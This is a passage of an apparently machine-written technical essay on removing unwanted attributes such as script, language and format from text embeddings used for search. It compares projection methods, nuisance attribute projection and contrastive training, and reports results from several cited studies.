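| US cases, MiniLM | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.735 |
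| Policy texts, E5-small | 0.713 | 0.687 | 0.284 | 0.215 |

Utility here means Recall@10, or topic-cluster purity for the policy texts. Deleting components hid the attribute at least as well as SAE-LEACE in every case, though for the news articles the difference could be due to chance. SAE-LEACE preserved more of the meaning in three of the six cases and less with MiniLM, so neither method is better overall. Both did worse on the Swiss court summaries than deleting only two components, because the additional directions contained meaning needed for the search.

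The choice of features also mattered little. Picking 32 features at random instead of the most informative ones raised the AUC on the Swiss court summaries only from 0.616 to 0.630. Using 32 random directions, without an autoencoder, gave a Recall@10 of 0.923, slightly above the 0.914 for the chosen features. However, language was easier to detect (0.819).

The formula for LEACE explains why random directions help. If the label is the dot product of a text's embedding with a direction d, its cross-covariance with the embeddings is Σd, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Multiplying by Σ scales d along each principal component in proportion to the variance there. LEACE therefore removes a direction weighted towards the leading components, even if d was random. When the team instead projected out the 32 chosen feature directions without this scaling, a linear probe could still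 identify the language almost perfectly (0.998).

Recall@10 still rose to 0.894 after that last edit, so search can improve greatly while the attribute stays readable. On the policy texts, by contrast, SAE-LEACE lowered the AUC for source by an average of 0.257 across the ten models but raised topic purity by only 0.003. K-means LEACE lowered the AUC by only 0.109 but raised purity by 0.123.

Broad edits fitted on the Swiss, US and policy texts also did some harm when applied to five unrelated legal searches. SAE-LEACE lowered the average score by 0.007 to 0.020, and deleting a matching number of components lowered it by 0.006 to 0.017. Edits that removed only a few dimensions generally had little effect. An archive that wants to reuse its embeddings for other purposes should therefore start with one or two components, or a few clusters, and remove more only if a test shows a benefit.

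### Why the largest direction may be meaning

Principal components rank directions by variance, and variance depends on how common an attribute is as well as on how strongly it affects each text. Suppose that a share p of the texts is in Cyrillic and the rest in Latin letters, and that the two groups' averages are a distance Δ apart. The variance that script adds along the line between them is

p(1 − p)Δ².

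Suppose also that half of the archive is about law, and that legal and other texts are 0.5 apart along another direction. Topic then adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625 to the variance. If Cyrillic and other texts are 1 apart and half of the texts are in Cyrillic, script adds 0.25 and is the first component. If only 2% are in Cyrillic, script adds about 0.02, so topic is the first component. Deleting that component removes the distinction users need, while the Cyrillic texts remain as far from the others as before and just as hard to find with a query in Latin letters.

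A common attribute can also account for little of the variance. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) tests positive and negative sentiment in short film reviews. A linear probe detects sentiment easily, but the direction between the two groups' averages accounts for only 2.4% of the variance in MiniLM's embeddings and 6.7% in E5-large's. MiniLM has 384 dimensions, so 2.4% is about nine times the share of an average dimension, but several other directions could still account for more.

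According to the paper, such an attribute has little influence on cosine similarity. If so, the attributes that principal components miss are often the ones that matter least. This holds for the average pair of texts but not for a small group, such as the 2% of texts in Cyrillic, because a problem can be serious for those texts and still add little to the overall variance.

There is also direct evidence that leading components mix meaning with other attributes. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of the difference between two groups with different meanings that lies in the directions a method treats as nuisance. The share was roughly 0.3 to 0.7 with principal components, depending on the model and layer, and about 0.001 with the paper's own method for separating meaning from nuisance. These measurements were made on internal states of text-generating models,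 so the shares may differ for pooled embeddings.

Deleting leading components can still be a good default for general text. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) builds sentence embeddings by averaging fixed word vectors, computes the components from 100,000 random sentences, and drops the first few. It reports that this helps remove information irrelevant to meaning. A large random sample probably has no single dominant topic, but an archive of court decisions may well have one.

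### Differences between texts that mean the same

Matching texts avoid this confusion between meaning and variance. In the notation of Fan and colleagues, an embedding is x = m + c + u + e, where m is the meaning, c and u are labelled and unlabelled attributes, and e is noise. If two texts have the same meaning, subtracting one embedding from the other cancels m:

x − x′ = (c − c′) + (u − u′) + (e − e′).

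The difference between the embeddings of two versions of a text reflects every attribute that varies between them, labelled or not. An archive can compute these differences for many pairs, find the few directions along which they are largest, and subtract each embedding's projection onto those directions. If each text has more than two versions, the archive can subtract the average of their embeddings from each one and use the results in place of the pairwise differences.

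Software can easily produce many pairs of texts that have the same content but differ in language or format, as it can for an audit. If each attribute shifts all texts in the same way, ten languages and four formats need at most 9 + 3 = 12 directions, as with stacked labels. Domain is harder to include because few news articles have the same content as a court decision.

The mix of pairs affects which directions rank highest. Suppose script differs in a share f of the pairs and moves the embedding by a distance a, while format differs in a share g and moves it by b. If the two shifts are at right angles and independent, the average squared difference is fa² along the script direction and gb² along the format direction. A format change that occurs in only a few pairs can therefore be indistinguishable from noise. Each attribute should vary often and independently of the others.

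Pairs have a further advantage when an attribute is correlated with meaning. In the earlier example of German and French texts, each embedding was aCu + bDv, where C is the language, D the domain, and r their correlation. The average German text differs from the average French one by 2(au + brv), which includes part of the domain. A German text and its French translation share a domain, so they differ only by 2au. Projecting out u removes the language component and leaves the domain unchanged.

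As with JSE, this suits search but doesn't hide the attribute, since the domain still gives a clue to the language.

### From speaker recognition to text

This method comes from speaker recognition, where it is called nuisance attribute projection. A system that verifies a caller's identity has to recognize the same voice over different telephones and in different rooms. Karam and Campbell (2009), in *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification*, describe the projection as a way to remove the variability these differences cause. The speaker recognition version uses different recordings of one speaker where the text version uses texts with the same meaning.

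*NAP and WCCN* (Kajarekar and Stolcke, 2007) compares the projection with a related technique, within-class covariance normalization. Both start from a matrix that describes how recordings of the same speaker vary. The projection deletes the directions with the most variation, while the normalization shrinks directions according to how much they vary. Shrinking might suit text when a direction contains both script and meaning, since it would keep some of each.

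The projection Huang and colleagues used to reduce the preference for machine-written passages is a one-direction version of this method. They could average the differences of 1,100 pairs because every pair has the same order, from human to machine. They computed the direction from rewrites by Llama 2, but removing it also reduced the preference for rewrites by a newer model, Qwen3-32B, in 23 of 25 combinations of search model and test set.

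Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, apply the full method to language. They prompt LLaMA-2-7B, a text-generating model rather than a trained embedding model, to sum up a sentence in one word, and use the last token's vector as the embedding. In these embeddings, a sentence was more similar to an unrelated sentence in its own language than to its translation in 36.2% of comparisons.

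To find the directions to remove, the team took 1,500 sentences, each in 15 languages, and subtracted the average of each sentence's 15 vectors from each of those vectors. They kept the 14 strongest directions in what remained. They removed these directions inside the model, at every layer from the 17th on, so the edit also affects later computation. The table compares this with other ways of choosing the directions. The last three columns show scores on tests of finding a sentence's translation, where 100 is perfect.

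| Directions removed | English tasks | Tatoeba | FLORES | BUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 13.0 | 25.4 | 44.3 |
| Random | 46.8 | 12.2 | 24.9 | 43.1 |
| Differences between language averages | 50.0 | 43.0 | 40.9 | 90.9 |
| From groups of unrelated sentences | 52.3 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 95.7 |
| From groups of translations | 54.6 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 97.1 |

In the fourth row, each group still had one sentence per language, but the sentences were not translations of each other. Subtracting the group average then leaves the differences between languages plus 14/15 of the variation in meaning, so the method is nearly the same as computing principal components for the whole multilingual collection. This comparison suggests that most of the improvement doesn't depend on matching texts, and that correct translations add another 1 to 5 points. That gain would probably be larger in a collection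 where meaning varies more strongly than language.

Removing more than 14 directions gradually lowered the score on English tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that the additional directions encode some meaning. Their edit also improved results in eight languages outside the 15 they had used to find the directions. Three of the eight, Korean, Bengali and Telugu, have scripts that none of the 15 use.

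The gain on English tasks is harder to explain, because an offset shared by all the English texts should hardly affect their ranking. The removed directions must therefore contain something that varies between English texts, or the edit must improve what later layers compute. The experiment also can't separate script from language, because each of the 15 languages appears in only one script.

None of these tests used pairs that differ only in script or layout. The tables that Bhandari and colleagues wrote out in many formats suggest that the projection could remove the part of the HTML or LaTeX shift that all tables share, but not the shifts from shuffled rows, which vary by table.

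### Training on two scripts

If the encoder doesn't recognize a word written in Latin letters, no projection will match it to its native spelling, so the model needs further training. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends contrastive training on pairs that share the relevant content but differ in the nuisance attribute.

Chari, Ounis and MacAvaney (2025), in *Lost in Transliteration*, did this for script. They took Chinese and Russian translations of MS MARCO and used software to convert the queries to Latin letters, leaving the passages in their native script. They trained BGE-M3 on native queries, on converted ones, or on an even mixture of the two. The scores below measure how near the top of the results the first relevant passage appears, from 0 (never in the first ten) to 1 (always first).

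| Queries used for training | Chinese, native | Chinese, Latin | Russian, native | Russian, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.234 | 0.008 | 0.244 | 0.124 |
| Native script only | 0.273 | 0.007 | 0.284 | 0.124 |
| Half native, half Latin | 0.264 | 0.138 | 0.277 | 0.263 |
| Latin letters only | 0.211 | 0.161 | 0.279 | 0.268 |

Before training, changing the script of the query lowered the score by 97% in Chinese and 49% in Russian. Training on queries in both scripts reduced the gap between scripts from 0.226 to 0.126 in Chinese and from 0.120 to 0.014 in Russian. Training only on native-script queries didn't help with Latin-script ones, so the improvement comes from training on both scripts and not just from more training.

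Adding a reranker to the untrained system raised the score for Russian queries in Latin letters from 0.124 to 0.195, but barely changed the score for Chinese queries in Latin letters. A reranker can only sort the passages that the embedding search returns, and for these Chinese queries the first 1,000 results contained 5.5% of the relevant passages.

The benefits were smaller on a collection of Chinese and Russian news. With mixed training, the score for Russian queries in Latin letters rose from 0.203 to 0.329, but the score for native Russian queries fell from 0.437 to 0.392. For Chinese, the Latin score rose only from 0.003 to 0.070, and the native score fell from 0.428 to 0.389. On this collection, Chari and colleagues didn't test the model trained only on native queries, so the losses may come from training on MS MARCO and not from mixing scripts.

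Part of the remaining gap may come from information lost in the conversion rather than from script itself. The software turned the Chinese query for "treatment of peanut allergy" into "huashengguomindezhiliao", without spaces or tone marks, and many Chinese words share a spelling in this form. The converted query returned mostly general documents about medicine, while the original returned mainly documents about allergies.

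The two texts in such a pair differ slightly in meaning. If each conversion loses something different, the errors spread over many directions and have little effect on a projection based on the leading ones. But if every conversion loses the same kind of detail, one of the leading directions can correspond to that detail, and the projection will then remove it from all texts. Training on the pairs would likewise teach the model to disregard it.

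### Training on two styles

Adeola's training on facts and style shows how the choice of pairs affects what a model learns. The training used 66,610 triplets like those in Adeola's test and required the model to score the wordy rewrite above the near-copy with a changed fact. The rewrite's average similarity to the original rose from 0.83 to 0.98, and the near-copy's fell from 0.99 to 0.95. The gap shifted in the rewrite's favor in 98.5% of the test triplets, but the near-copy still ranked first in most of them.

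The model also became less sensitive to style on an outside collection, where the average similarity between versions of a text in different styles rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But part of this increase was a general loss of contrast, because the model gave almost all pairs of texts higher similarity scores. The average similarity of sentences that contradict each other rose from 0.30 to 0.80. When Adeola searched the outside collection for other versions of the same text, the share of correct results fell from 98.8% to 88.4%.

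The training also led the model to treat omissions as errors. The rewrites were supposed to keep every fact, so no training pair included an accurate text that left out details. Human experts gave a summary of a football article full marks for accuracy, but training lowered its similarity to the article from 0.91 to 0.45. Across 1,600 summaries, the correlation between similarity and the experts' accuracy ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

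The texts the model had to compare also differed systematically in style and length. One language model wrote all the rewrites, which were usually much longer than the originals, while the near-copies kept the original style. The model might have learned to favor the wordy style rather than to ignore style. Length alone is an unlikely explanation, because longer rewrites had no advantage over shorter ones after training. Near-copies with both a changed fact and a new style would be a better test. People would also need to check a sample of the rewrites, because Adeola did not measure how often the language model accidentally changed a fact.

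Neither training nor projection removes an attribute that never varies within the pairs. Because Adeola had normalized the whitespace, the model couldn't learn that stray line breaks don't matter. For simple formatting, cleaning the text before embedding it may be enough, and *The Proxy Presumption* recommends similar steps for length, structure and tone. The archive then has to clean every new document and query in the same way and keep any layout that contains meaning, such as the rows and columns of a table.
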